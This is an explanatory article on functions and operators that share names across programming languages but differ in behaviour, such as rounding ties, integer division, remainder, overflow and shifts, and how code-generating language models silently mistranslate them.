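# Same-named functions and operators across programming languages as a source of silent errors in code-generating language models

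## What same-named functions are and why their errors are silent

Programming languages borrow names from one another. Most have a function called `round`, or something close to it, that turns 2.7 into 3, and many use `%` for the remainder after a division. But the exact rules vary, so the same name can give different results for the same input in different languages. Human programmers have made mistakes because of this for decades. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write and translate a great deal of code, and they make these mistakes too, often by keeping the familiar name and missing the different rule.

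Suppose a Python program contains this line:

```python
total = round(price)
```

A language model translates it into Java:

```java
long total = Math.round(price);
```

For a price of 2.5, the Python line gives 2 and the Java line gives 3. The difference is easy to miss because both lines give 2 for 2.3 and 3 for 2.7.

The number 2.5 is a tie because it lies exactly halfway between 2 and 3. Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2, as the release notes for version 3.0 explain. Java's documentation, as quoted in Microsoft's *Math.Round Method*, describes "ties rounding to positive infinity", so 2.5 becomes 3. Some ties give the same result in both languages, since 1.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4 under either rule. The Java program starts normally and prints a number without any warning.

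Neither language has a bug here. When a user reported Python's rounding as a fault, Storchaka (2018) answered on Python's bug tracker that it "works as documented" and quoted the rule. Java also offers Python's rule under another name. Oracle, which maintains Java, documents that `Math.rint` sends ties to the even number, so a correct translation was available. Java's developers did treat a different rounding result as a defect. `Math.round` used to add 0.5 and round down, which gave 1 for 0.49999999999999994, the largest number below one half that the format can hold. OpenJDK's *JDK 6430675* describes the method as "operating as defined" but very surprising on that input, and the developers fixed it. Nobody wants that result, whereas many people want 2.5 to round to 2 and many others want 3.

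A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result, and a built-in is a function that comes with the language. An operator does the same job through a symbol, such as `+` or `%`. The semantics of a piece of code are what it does when it runs; the two lines above look almost alike but have different semantics. A same-named function or operator has the same or nearly the same name or symbol in two languages but returns different results on some inputs. An input for which the results differ, like 2.5, is a diverging input.

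A code model is a language model that people use to write, translate or edit program code. When it translates, the source language is the one the code starts in and the target language is the one it ends up in. A silent error is a fault that lets the program compile and run without an error message but gives a wrong result on some inputs. (To compile a program is to convert it into a form that the machine can run, and the compiler, the tool that does this, rejects code that breaks the language's formal rules.)

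### How a code model writes a line

A code model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The model takes the request and the code it has produced so far, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model then picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the most likely, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a special end token or reaches the token limit.

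In the worked case, once the Java text reads `long total = Math.`, the next token could be `round`, `rint`, `floor` or anything else. No step in generation runs the finished line on 2.5. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) describes this as a general problem in translation, because the models work with token probabilities and have no built-in check of meaning. A translation can therefore look plausible and still be wrong.

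Many code models now work as agents that can compile their code, run tests and try again. This helps a great deal with faults that produce an error message. But the agent has no sign of a silent error unless one of the tests happens to include an input for which the same-named functions give different results.

### The three settings

The problem comes up when a code model translates a program, writes one from a description, or edits a project that mixes languages. These settings differ in where the right answer comes from.

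In translation, the source program determines the correct behavior. *RulER* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as producing a program in the target language that performs the same functionality as the source program. If the Python original returns 2 for 2.5, the translation must too. Mistakes are therefore easiest to identify in translation, and much of the clearest evidence comes from it. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved scientific software from Fortran to Python and found that models replaced Fortran's rounding function `ANINT` with `np.round`, from Python's numerical library NumPy. These names are less alike, but `np.round` is still an obvious counterpart with a different rule for ties. At 2.5, Fortran gives 3 and NumPy gives 2. The problem persists in newer models. On 50 snippets containing `ANINT` or the related function `NINT`, Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated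 34.5 on average. It also sometimes added 0.5 and rounded down, which is the formula Java once used and has the same fault.

A description in ordinary English specifies much less. One exercise for code models is to write a function `rounded_avg` that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the average to the nearest integer and returns the result in binary. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compares two answers in Rust. One computes `(m + n) / 2` and the other computes `(m + n + 1) / 2`. Rust drops the fraction when it divides integers, so the answers differ exactly when m + n is odd. The paper judges the first answer wrong on those inputs and the second right. That judgment seems hasty, because the average is then halfway between two integers and "round to the nearest integer" doesn't specify which to choose. Python's `round` would match the first answer on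 half of these ties and the second on the other half.

A code model may give the same answer each time despite this kind of ambiguity. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes a failure in which the model settles on one wrong interpretation and gives no sign that the task description was ambiguous. Five matching programs from five requests are therefore weak evidence that the programs do what the person wanted.

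The third setting is the project that mixes languages, which is a common way to build software, as *Leveraging Language Models for Log Statement Generation in Multilingual Scenarios* (2026) notes. *CrossPL* (2025) adds that code linking one language to another is prevalent in such projects and essential to them. The parts of these projects have to agree with each other. For example, a shop's web page might round a price in JavaScript while its server rounds the same price in Python. In *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, a thread on the Python developers' mailing list, a user asking why Python differed from so many other languages showed JavaScript's `Math.round(2.5)` returning 3. Python 3's `round(2.5)` returns 2, so the customer would see a price of 3 but be charged 2. Each half follows its own language's documentation, and a code model that edits one half can create the mismatch without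 writing a line that is wrong by itself.

*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 171 real tasks that require coordinated changes to two or more code repositories, covering 13 languages in total. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 60.34% of the tasks that stay within one language and 54.55% of those that span several. Differences between languages may not explain this gap, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about equally well on both kinds (52.59% and 52.73%). The benchmark does not isolate same-named functions, but it shows that agents now attempt this sort of work and fail at much of it.

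### The four outcomes of a mismatch

When a code model uses a name from one language in another where it behaves differently, the result may be a compiler error, a crash, or wrong output on most inputs or only a few. In practice, these outcomes differ in how soon someone notices the error.

A compiler error is the best of these outcomes. Python's `math.log` accepts a second number as the base of the logarithm, while Java's `Math.log` accepts one number and computes only the natural logarithm. A model in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) copied the two-number call into Java, where it cannot compile. TransCoder, the early translation model from *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), turned Python's `min(A)`, the smallest item in a list, into Java's `Math.min(A)`, which only compares two numbers. Compilers catch these errors because they check types,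 the kinds of values each function accepts and returns. Biagiola and colleagues cite an estimate that about 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript, a typed variant of JavaScript, are type errors. But `Math.round(price)` takes a number and returns a number, so it passes a type check.

A crash comes later, when the program is running and stops with an error message. In JavaScript the expression `"5" + 1` produces the text "51", while in Python it halts the program, because Python has no rule for adding a number to a piece of text. Python usually doesn't check for such errors until the line runs. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) studied 6,164 translations by GPT-4o and other older models and found virtually no compilation errors in the Python output, which failed mostly at run time. Functions with no counterpart in the target language can also lead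 to crashes. Python's `eval` runs a piece of text as code, and Java and C++ have no built-in equivalent, so models write their own replacement, which is often incomplete and crashes.

Jin and colleagues give an example, again from TransCoder, of an error that produces a wrong result on most inputs. Java's `substring(2, 4)` returns the characters from position 2 up to but not including position 4, while C++'s `substr(2, 4)` returns *four characters* starting at position 2. On the text "abcdef", the first returns "cd" and the second returns "cdef". The C++ line compiles and runs without an error message, so the error is silent, but almost any test would reveal it because the two functions agree only in special cases, such as when the extract starts at position 0 or runs to the end of the text.

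Rounding belongs to the last kind, where only a few inputs give wrong results. So does `%` in most programs, because its result can differ between languages only when a number is negative. Rabbi and colleagues observe that the result then takes the sign of the divisor in Python but the sign of the number being divided in Java and C, so −4 % 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in Java.

Whether two same-named functions give different results on most inputs or only a few therefore depends on the data as well as on the functions. *A test-free semantic mistakes localization framework in Neural Code Translation* (2024) describes how Codex, an early OpenAI code model, kept Python's `s.replace('-', '')` when translating code to JavaScript. Python removes every hyphen, but JavaScript removes only the first. If the program handles dates such as 2026-12-05, it is wrong every time. If it handles surnames, it is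 wrong only for those with two or more hyphens, so the error might not appear for a year.

### Why errors on a few inputs survive

A reviewer who sees `round` in the old program and `Math.round` in the new one has no apparent reason to check further. Jin and colleagues point out that finding a semantic error in a translation requires a developer proficient in both languages to compare the programs closely, often line by line. Even that reviewer may miss the error, since researchers writing about rounding differences can misstate the rules. Rabbi and colleagues, in a passage warning about rounding, group Java with C and C++ as languages that typically round ties away from zero. That rule would turn −2.5 into −3, but Java's `Math.round` returns −2.

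People also make this mistake when writing code. Psychologists call it negative transfer when someone applies what is true of one language to another where it is false. *It's Like Python But* (2018) presents a tool for teaching R to Python programmers, built around warnings about such mistakes. A reviewer with the same habits as the code model is unlikely to catch the errors those habits cause.

Testing works better, but only if a test includes an input on which the two functions differ. Python's `round` and Java's `Math.round` disagree on five of the thousand prices from 0.00 to 9.99: 0.50, 2.50, 4.50, 6.50 and 8.50. Ten test prices drawn at random would miss all five about 95% of the time. A tester who remembers to include a tie might well choose 1.50, where the two functions agree. Dai and colleagues raise the same problem with `ANINT` and `np.round`, which also agree at 1.5. *Kaizen*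 (2026), a study of model-translated programs for high-performance computing, concludes that a translation that compiles and passes the developers' own tests may be perfectly correct or completely wrong.

Python 3.0 changed how `round` handles ties, which earlier versions rounded away from zero, so the function has two meanings within a single language. On the project's bug tracker, Python developer Dickinson (2009) called the change "particularly evil". Dickinson thought it was likely to cause bugs that people discover late, because the results would change silently and "just for a few values of x".

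A difference on only a few inputs can still cause errors. Quantum ESPRESSO, a widely used program for simulating materials, uses `ANINT` to find the nearest copy of an atom in a structure that repeats in every direction. If the repeating cell is 8 units wide and two atoms are 4 units apart, the usual formula subtracts 8 × `ANINT`(4/8) from the distance. Fortran's `ANINT` rounds 0.5 to 1, which leaves −4, while `np.round` rounds it to 0, which leaves 4. Dai and colleagues report a flip of this kind in the program's dipole routine, which deals with how electric charge is spread out. The different rounding rule changed all three components of the result from −4 to 4. Atoms in crystals often sit exactly halfway across a cell, so ties are ordinary inputs for this program.

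## Rounding functions and their rules for ties

The rounding functions of different languages agree on most numbers. They all round 2.3 to 2 and −2.7 to −3. At a tie, two integers are equally close, so each language needs a rule to choose between them. Three rules are common. Their formulas use floor, which gives the largest integer not above its input, so floor(2.7) is 2 and floor(−2.5) is −3.

Python 3's `round` and NumPy's `np.round` round ties to even. If x is a tie, the result is 2 × floor((x + 1/2) / 2), so 2.5 rounds to 2. Python's *Built-in Functions* gives 0 for both 0.5 and −0.5, and 2 for 1.5. NumPy's documentation gives 2.0 for both 1.5 and 2.5. The usual argument for this rule is that rounding every tie up skews totals upward. The user who started *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior* knew that argument but was not convinced.

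In Java and JavaScript, `Math.round` rounds ties toward positive infinity, so −3.5 becomes −3 and the result is floor(x + 1/2) for every x. This rule appears in both Java's documentation and the JavaScript standard, which is maintained by the committee TC39.

C's `round`, Go's `math.Round` and Fortran's `ANINT` round ties away from zero. The formula is sign(x) × floor(|x| + 1/2). *The round functions* reproduces the C standard's wording, "rounding halfway cases away from zero", and Debian's copy of the Linux manual page, *round.3*, gives −1.0 for −0.5. Go's example code prints −11.0 for −10.5. For Fortran, GCC's *ANINT* describes an equivalent rule, which adds 0.5 to a positive number, or subtracts 0.5 from any other, and then drops the fraction.

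| x | Ties to even (Python 3, NumPy) | Ties toward positive infinity (Java, JavaScript) | Ties away from zero (C, Go, Fortran) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1.5 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| −2.5 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Python and Java round exactly half of all ties differently. Any tie can be written as k + 1/2, where k is an integer. Java always returns k + 1, while Python returns whichever of k and k + 1 is even, so the results differ only when k is even. They differ for −1.5, where k is −2, but match for −2.5, where k is −3. Whenever they differ, Java's result is larger by one, so the differences add up over a long column of numbers instead of canceling.

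Python and C also disagree on half of all ties, but a different half, which includes −0.5 and −2.5 but not −1.5. Java and C disagree on all negative ties and no positive ones. A program that handles only prices would never show this difference, but one that handles temperatures might.

In Python 2, `round` rounded ties away from zero. Dickinson (2013) wrote in *Document round half to even rule for floats* that the newer of the language's two ways of formatting numbers as text rounded them to even in version 2.7, and that version 2.6 was "different again". Python 3 changed both the tie rule for `round` and the type of its result. In Python 2, `round(0.5)` and `round(1.5)` printed 1.0 and 2.0 (alexd2, 2013), while in Python 3 they print 0 and 2.

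### The two meanings of "up" in Java

Rabbi and colleagues mistakenly say that Java rounds ties away from zero. The error is common and shows up only with negative ties. It is understandable, because Java's documentation used to describe `Math.round` as "ties rounding up".

Java's `Math.round` turns −0.5 into 0, but `HALF_UP`, one of the rounding modes for Java's decimal arithmetic, turns it into −1. In August 2013 Dmitry Nadezhin asked on a Java developers' mailing list what "up" meant for `Math.round`. Nadezhin thought the two should match. Steele (2013), in *Java 8 RFR 8010430*, replied that the language's first specification, which Steele had co-written, defined `Math.round` as adding 1/2 and taking the floor. The phrase "ties rounding up" was a later, "perhaps unfortunately worded" shorthand. OpenJDK replaced it with "ties rounding to positive infinity".

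The name and meaning of `HALF_UP` did not change. The Android Developers table of rounding modes shows that it rounds −2.5 to −3. A later complaint, OpenJDK's *Misleading documentation in java.math.RoundingMode*, objected that Java uses "up" in an unusual sense, and the developers closed it as "Not an Issue".

Java uses all three rules. OpenJDK's *Document default rounding mode in NumberFormat* records that, of two Java tools for turning numbers into text, `NumberFormat` sends ties to even by default, while `Formatter` uses `HALF_UP`. The developers documented the inconsistency but left it in place because a change would have broken existing programs. For the ties 2.5 and −2.5, `Math.round` gives 3 and −2, `NumberFormat` gives 2 and −2, and `Formatter` gives 3 and −3. A translator therefore has to know which Java function the program calls.

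CEL, a small language for writing conditions and rules, has official versions in Java, Go and C++. Its `math.round` should round ties away from zero. In May 2026, rayokota (2026) pointed out in *Fix math.round to use HALF_UP* that the Java version rounded them to even, so the same CEL expression could give different answers depending on which version ran it. The fix switched the Java version to `HALF_UP`. Java's own `Math.round`, despite sharing the CEL function's name, would have corrected only the positive ties.

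### Return types, missing values and very large numbers

Same-named rounding functions can also differ on inputs that are not ties, mostly because they return different types. Python 3's `round(x)` returns an integer limited in size only by memory, Java's `Math.round` returns a fixed-size integer, and the others return a floating-point number.

| Function | Type of result | Result for NaN | Result for 10²⁰ |
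|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 `round(x)` | integer of any size | stops with an error | 10²⁰ |
| Java `Math.round(x)` | 64-bit integer | 0 | 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 |
| JavaScript `Math.round(x)` | floating-point number | NaN | 10²⁰ |
| C `round(x)` | floating-point number | NaN | 10²⁰ |
| Go `math.Round(x)` | floating-point number | NaN | 10²⁰ |
| NumPy `np.round(x)` | floating-point number | NaN | 10²⁰ |

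NaN, short for "not a number", is a floating-point value for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Data tools also use it to mark missing measurements. A Python program that rounds a missing measurement to an integer stops with an error, but its Java translation continues with a 0. This error is silent because the 0 looks like a real measurement, and few reviewers would think to check for it.

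Kotlin, which runs on the same platform as Java, avoids this. Its *roundToLong* follows Java's rule for ties but raises an error for NaN.

The long number in the table is the largest that Java's 64-bit integer can hold, and `Math.round` returns it for anything larger. ClojureDocs' *round* explains this behavior for a function that follows Java's. Java also has a second `Math.round`, which takes a 32-bit floating-point number and returns a 32-bit integer. Its limit is 2,147,483,647, so it returns that for an input of three billion, a plausible figure for a company's revenue.

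The type of the result also affects later calculations. Python's `round(5.2)` and Java's `Math.round(5.2)` both correctly return the integer 5. However, `round(5.2) / 2` gives 2.5 in Python, while `Math.round(5.2) / 2` gives 2 in Java, because Java drops the fraction when it divides one integer by another.

MDN's *Math.round()* notes that the JavaScript function returns −0 for inputs from −0.5 up to but not including 0. Most code treats −0 and 0 alike, but dividing 1 by −0 in JavaScript gives minus infinity.

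### Rounding to cents

Python's `round` accepts a second input, the number of decimals to keep. `Math.round` has no such option in Java or JavaScript, so to keep two decimals, programmers usually multiply by 100, round, and divide by 100. The result can differ from Python's even where the tie rules agree.

The number 2.675 looks like a tie between 2.67 and 2.68. Ties to even would give 2.68, since 8 is even, but Python gives 2.67. Computers store floating-point numbers in binary, and most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Programiz prints the stored value of 2.675, which begins 2.67499999999999982. This is below the halfway point, so Python correctly rounds it down. Programiz also shows 2.665 becoming 2.67, where ties to even would give 2.66. It rounds up because its stored value is slightly above halfway.

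In Java, `Math.round(2.675 * 100) / 100.0` gives 2.68. The exact product of the stored value and 100 is slightly less than 267.5, but the nearest number the format can hold is 267.5. The multiplication therefore creates a tie, which Java rounds up to 268. NumPy uses much the same method, so its results can differ from those of Python's built-in `round`, even though both round ties to even. note.nkmk.me's *NumPy* shows `np.round(0.15, 1)` giving 0.2 and `round(0.15, 1)` giving 0.1.

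True ties are rare when rounding to two decimals. Of the hundred numbers between 0 and 1 that look like ties, from 0.005 to 0.995, only 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 have an exact binary form.

Exact decimal arithmetic avoids these complications, so only the tie rules matter. Suppose a shop keeps its prices in whole cents, charges 5% tax and rounds the tax on each item to a whole cent. The tax on a price of p cents is p/20 cents.

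| Price | Exact tax in cents | Python's rule | Java's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.30 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| $0.50 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| $0.70 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| $0.90 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |

A tie occurs when dividing p by 20 leaves a remainder of 10, which happens for one price in 20. Python's and Java's rules disagree on half of these ties, so they give different taxes for one price in 40, and Java's tax is always the higher by one cent. Over a million sales at evenly spread prices, Java's total would be about $250 higher.

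Real prices are not evenly spread, so how often the results differ depends on the shop. They would never differ if all its prices ended in 99 cents, but if all ended in 50 cents, they could differ for half of the prices, such as $0.50, $2.50 and $4.50.

The result changes again if the program stores prices in dollars as floating-point numbers. At $0.50, the computed tax is slightly above 0.025, so Python's `round` gives 0.03, as does the usual Java workaround. At $2.50, the computed tax is exactly 0.125, and Python gives 0.12 while Java gives 0.13. A tester who tried only the $0.50 item would conclude that the translation was correct.

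### Why `floor(x + 0.5)` fails

The formula floor(x + 1/2) is a correct description of Java's and JavaScript's rule in ordinary mathematics. As a line of code it is wrong for some inputs, because the addition itself has to round. That is how Java's old version of the formula came to give 1 for 0.49999999999999994, and the bug report from OpenJDK works through the arithmetic:

1. Stored in the 64-bit format, the input is exactly 1/2 − 2⁻⁵⁴.
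2. Adding 1/2 gives 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴ in exact arithmetic.
3. The format can't hold that sum. The nearest numbers it can hold are 1 − 2⁻⁵³ and 1, and the sum lies exactly halfway between them.
4. Floating-point addition resolves this tie by choosing the number whose last binary digit is 0, which is 1.
5. The floor of 1 is 1, so the code returns 1 instead of 0.

A note in the JavaScript standard once encouraged this mistake by describing `Math.round(x)` as the same as `Math.floor(x + 0.5)` except for some inputs at or below zero. TC39's *20.2.2.28 Math.round* lists four JavaScript engines (the programs that run JavaScript code) that followed the note and so broke the rule it was meant to explain. The current standard includes a warning that the two can differ.

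The error came back in 2026, when parkjuny (2026), in *Incorrect Math.round Result via floor(x+0.5) JIT Fast Path*, reported it on April 18 in JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari browser. JavaScriptCore converts code that runs often into faster machine code, and for some uses of `Math.round` the faster version computed `floor(x + 0.5)`. The report's test program rounded 0.49999999999999994 and got 0. It then called the same function 200,000 times with other numbers, tried the first input again and got 1. An ordinary test calls a function only a few times, so it would have missed the error even with the right input. The developers committed a fix on May 12.

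The formula also fails for very large numbers. Between 2⁵² and 2⁵³ the 64-bit format can hold only whole numbers, so x + 0.5 is always halfway between two of them and the addition rounds to the even one. If x is odd, the result is x + 1. The first number to fail is 2⁵² + 1, about 4.5 quadrillion. *JavaScript's Tricky Rounding* (ridiculousfish, 2018) gives 2⁵² as an example, but that number is even and comes back unchanged. In the 32-bit format the failures start at much smaller numbers. A user's report to OpenJDK showed that Java's `Math.round` added 1 to odd whole numbers from 8,388,609 upward.

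A safer method, which ridiculousfish credits to Steve Canon, takes the floor first and then looks at what is left over. In Python it could look like this:

```python
import math

def round_ties_up(x):
    whole = math.floor(x)
    return whole + 1 if x - whole >= 0.5 else whole
```

The floor of 0.49999999999999994 is 0 and the remainder is still below 0.5, so the function returns 0. It rounds ties as Java does but handles NaN and very large numbers differently.

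Programmers have long found rounding hard to implement correctly. Go had no rounding function until version 1.10, and DavidR91 (2017), in *math*, asked for one because projects kept copying flawed versions from each other. In the discussion, a user called mpx listed ways in which simple versions fail and posted a more careful one, but later marked that as wrong too. A developer of the database CockroachDB wrote that two people had worked on the problem for half a day before giving up on floating-point arithmetic and converting to decimals.

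Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes translated Fortran's `ANINT` as `math.floor(x+0.5)`. Dai and colleagues point out that this fails just below 0.5, but it also rounds every negative tie incorrectly. For example, it turns −2.5 into −2, where `ANINT` gives −3. The other mistranslation, `np.round`, which the researchers refuted with a machine-checked proof, handles 0.49999999999999994 correctly but fails on half of all ties, both positive and negative.

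## Division, remainder and other arithmetic operators

Dividing one integer by another also requires a rounding rule if the result must be an integer. Python's `//` rounds down, while Java's `/` rounds toward zero. Both return 2 for 7/3, but for −7/3 Python returns −3 and Java returns −2.

When a is divided by b, floored division gives the quotient q = floor(a/b), and truncated division gives q = trunc(a/b), where trunc drops the fraction, so trunc(−2.7) is −2. In both cases the remainder is r = a − b × q, so a different quotient gives a different remainder. For −7 and 3, Python uses floored division and gives the remainder −7 − 3 × (−3) = 2, while Java uses truncated division and gives −7 − 3 × (−2) = −1. C gives the same quotient and remainder as Java. JavaScript has no integer division operator for ordinary numbers, but its `%` also gives −1.

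The Python documentation's *Expressions* chapter and Oracle's *Expressions*, part of the Java specification, both require the quotient and remainder to fit together in this way. Oracle lists the Java results for 5 and 3 with every combination of signs, and the blog post *integer division* sets Python's beside them:

| a | b | Python `a // b` | Python `a % b` | Java `a / b` | Java `a % b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
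| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −5 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −5 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Dickinson noted in 2017 that C's 1999 standard requires integer division to discard the fraction, whereas the 1989 standard let each compiler choose which way to round when the dividend is negative. Most compilers discarded the fraction anyway, but the source code of a very old C program may not be enough to determine what it should do.

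The two kinds of division differ exactly when a and b have opposite signs and b does not divide a. To see why, let x be the exact quotient a/b. If x is an integer, floor and trunc both leave it unchanged, and if x is positive, both round it down. That leaves negative values of x that are not integers. For these, floor gives the integer below x and trunc gives the integer above, so trunc(x) = floor(x) + 1 and the quotients differ by 1. Subtracting the truncated remainder from the floored one gives:

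(a − b × floor(x)) − (a − b × trunc(x)) = b × (trunc(x) − floor(x)) = b

Python's remainder is therefore Java's plus b. With a divisor of 12, the results differ for 11 out of every 12 negative numbers, so one negative test value will usually reveal the error. That makes it much easier to find than a rounding error, provided someone tests a negative number.

### Odd numbers and wrap-around

A common way to check whether an integer is odd is `x % 2 == 1`. This works for every integer in Python. In Java, `-3 % 2` is −1, so the check returns false for −3, as it does for every negative odd number. The error is silent because false is an ordinary result of the check. Testing with −4 won't reveal it, since the remainder is 0 in both languages. The check `x % 2 != 0` works in both.

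Another common use of `%` is to wrap an index around when stepping backward through a list. Suppose a slideshow has n photos, numbered from 0, and the "previous" button computes `(i - 1) % n`. At photo 0, Python gives n − 1, the last photo, but Java gives −1.

What happens next depends on how the program uses the number. If the program uses it as an array position, as in `photos[-1]`, Java stops with an error. JavaScript returns `undefined` for an ordinary array, and the program carries on. C doesn't check array positions, so the program may read whatever is in memory just before the array, or crash. If the number isn't used as a position, there is usually no error in any of these languages. A calendar that numbers the days of the week from 0 to 6 might save day −1 to a file, and a later check for day 6 would never match.

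Python's designers chose floored division with this kind of calculation in mind. Reedy (2017), in *Clarify programming faq*, quotes the official explanation, whose example is finding what a clock that now reads 10 showed 200 hours ago. Python computes `-190 % 12` as 2, the right answer, while Dickinson worked out that C gives −10. *Why Python's Integer Division Floors* reproduces another example from Python's creator, Guido van Rossum. Computers often store a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and `t % 86400` turns that into the time of day. One second before 1970, t is −1. Python gives 86,399, which is 23:59:59, and Java gives −1. The difference would show up in a program that handles dates of birth before 1970, but not in one that handles only recent dates.

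Java's `Math.floorDiv` and `Math.floorMod` follow Python's rule, so `Math.floorMod(i - 1, n)` is a correct translation. In languages without such a function, programmers often write `((a % n) + n) % n`, which works for a positive `n` as long as `(a % n) + n` doesn't overflow the integer type.

### Integer and real division

The `/` operator divides integers differently across languages. In Python 3 and JavaScript, it keeps the fractional part of the result. In C, Go and Java, it drops the fractional part if both numbers are integers. Python's *PEP 238* gives 3/2 as 1.5 and 1/4 as 0.25 when the fraction is kept; Java would return 1 and 0. The results differ whenever the division leaves a remainder, so most tests will reveal code that assumes the wrong behavior.

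It can still slip through where the numbers usually divide evenly or where a slightly low answer looks reasonable. If a product has one four-star and one five-star rating, Python computes an average of 4.5. A Java translation that divides the integers 9 and 2 gets 4. Declaring the result as a floating-point number doesn't help, because Java divides first and converts afterward:

```java
double average = 9 / 2;   // 4.0
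```

Zadka and van Rossum (2001), in *Changing the Division Operator*, called Python's original `/` ambiguous because it floored the result for integers but not for floating-point numbers. One commenter on van Rossum's blog Python History gave a favorite example of a buggy program, a function that divided the sum of a list by its length. Python 2.2 introduced `//` for floored division, and Python 3.0 completed the change by making `/` always keep the fraction. A translator therefore needs to know which version of Python a program uses. For −7/2, Python 2 gives −4, Python 3 gives −3.5 and Java gives −3.

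Neither of Python 3's division operators reproduces Java's `/` on integers. A code model that knows to replace `/` with `//` will get every positive case right and still turn −3 into −4. Another common attempt is `int(a / b)`, which does truncate, but `a / b` is a floating-point number and can't hold every large integer exactly. Dividing 9,007,199,254,740,993 by 1 this way gives a result that is too low by one. A safe version stays with integers throughout:

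```python
def divide_toward_zero(a, b):
    q = abs(a) // abs(b)
    return q if (a < 0) == (b < 0) else -q
```

Python and Java also handle division by zero differently. Python raises an error for both integers and floating-point numbers. Java raises one only for integers, and according to Oracle, floating-point division by zero returns infinity or NaN instead. If a Python program averages an empty list by dividing 0.0 by 0, it stops with an error, while its Java translation continues with NaN.

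### Overflow

Addition and multiplication are safer than division for small integers, but large results can overflow in Java, whose integers, unlike Python's, have a fixed size. When a result overflows, meaning it falls outside the range of its type, Java keeps only the lowest binary digits and raises no error, according to Oracle's specification. For an `int`, the 32-bit type, this amounts to adding or subtracting whatever multiple of 2³² (4,294,967,296) brings the result into range.

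A function that multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n returns 479,001,600 for n = 12 in both Python and Java. For n = 13, Python returns 6,227,020,800, but a Java version using `int` returns 1,932,053,504. The Java result is positive and has the right number of digits, so it doesn't look wrong. Using Java's 64-bit `long` fixes this case but fails from n = 21.

Integer division can overflow in Java. The smallest `int` is −2,147,483,648, and dividing it by −1 should give 2,147,483,648, which is one more than the largest `int`. Under Oracle's specification, the result is the original negative number. OpenJDK's *Javadoc of floorDiv() and floorMod() families is inaccurate in some places* describes the same overflow for `floorDiv`, so `floorDiv` matches Python's `//` except on this pair of inputs.

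Unsigned integers in C, which can't be negative, wrap around in a similar way. Overflow of signed integers is undefined, meaning that the C standard doesn't restrict what the program may do. A compiler can assume that this overflow never happens and remove a programmer's check for it, such as `if (x + 1 < x)`. The same program may then behave differently depending on the compiler's settings. JavaScript's ordinary numbers are floating-point, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³.

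Translation in the other direction fails when the original program relies on wrapping. Java computes a hash code for a piece of text by starting from 0 and, for each character, multiplying the total by 31 and adding the character's numerical code. A line-by-line Python translation gives the same result as Java for "hello", 99,162,322. For "hello!", Java wraps around to −1,220,935,281, but Python returns 3,074,032,015. A Python program that uses these hash codes to find records saved by a Java program will therefore find only some of them.

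A compiler can't flag any of this, because `int` is a valid type for a whole number. Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023) examined 1,725 faulty translations by GPT-4 in *Lost in Translation* and named one of the difficulties as choosing a data type that preserves the source program's behavior. In Java, `BigInteger` avoids silent overflow because it has no practical size limit for most programs, and `Math.multiplyExact` raises an error if the product doesn't fit.

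### Shifts

The operator `<<` shifts the binary digits of a number to the left. The Python documentation defines a shift by n places as multiplication by 2ⁿ, however large n is. When Java shifts an `int`, it uses only the lowest five binary digits of n, which gives the remainder after dividing n by 32. In Java, a shift by 32 places therefore leaves an `int` unchanged, and a shift by 33 moves its digits one place.

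| Expression | Python | Java `int` |
|---|---|---|
| `1 << 31` | 2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 |
| `1 << 32` | 4,294,967,296 | 1 |
| `5 >> 32` | 0 | 5 |
| `1 << -1` | stops with an error | −2,147,483,648 |

JavaScript behaves like Java here. Go returns 0 for a 32-bit number shifted left by 32 places, and C leaves the result undefined.

Programs often use shifts to pack many yes-or-no settings into one number. Suppose a Python program stores a user's permission k as `1 << k`. In a Java translation using `int`, permission 32 has the same value as permission 0, so granting one grants the other. The program works until someone adds the 33rd permission. The correct Java expression is `1L << 32`, because the type of the number on the left determines how Java shifts. Changing only the variable's type to `long` doesn't fix the error, since `long mask = 1 << 32;` still stores 1.

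Python and Java agree on right shifts of negative numbers for ordinary shift distances. Both round down, so `-7 >> 1` gives −4 in either language. Java's `x >> 1` is therefore a correct translation of Python's `x // 2`, while the more natural `x / 2` is wrong for negative odd numbers.

### The two meanings of `^`

In R, MATLAB and Excel, `^` raises a number to a power, so `5 ^ 2` is 25. In Python, Java, C and JavaScript, it means exclusive-or, which compares two integers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. Agilearn's *Numeric types and operators reference* gives an example with 1100 and 1010, the binary forms of 12 and 10. They differ in the middle two digits, so `12 ^ 10` is 0110, or 6, in these languages, while in R, MATLAB and Excel it is about 62 billion.

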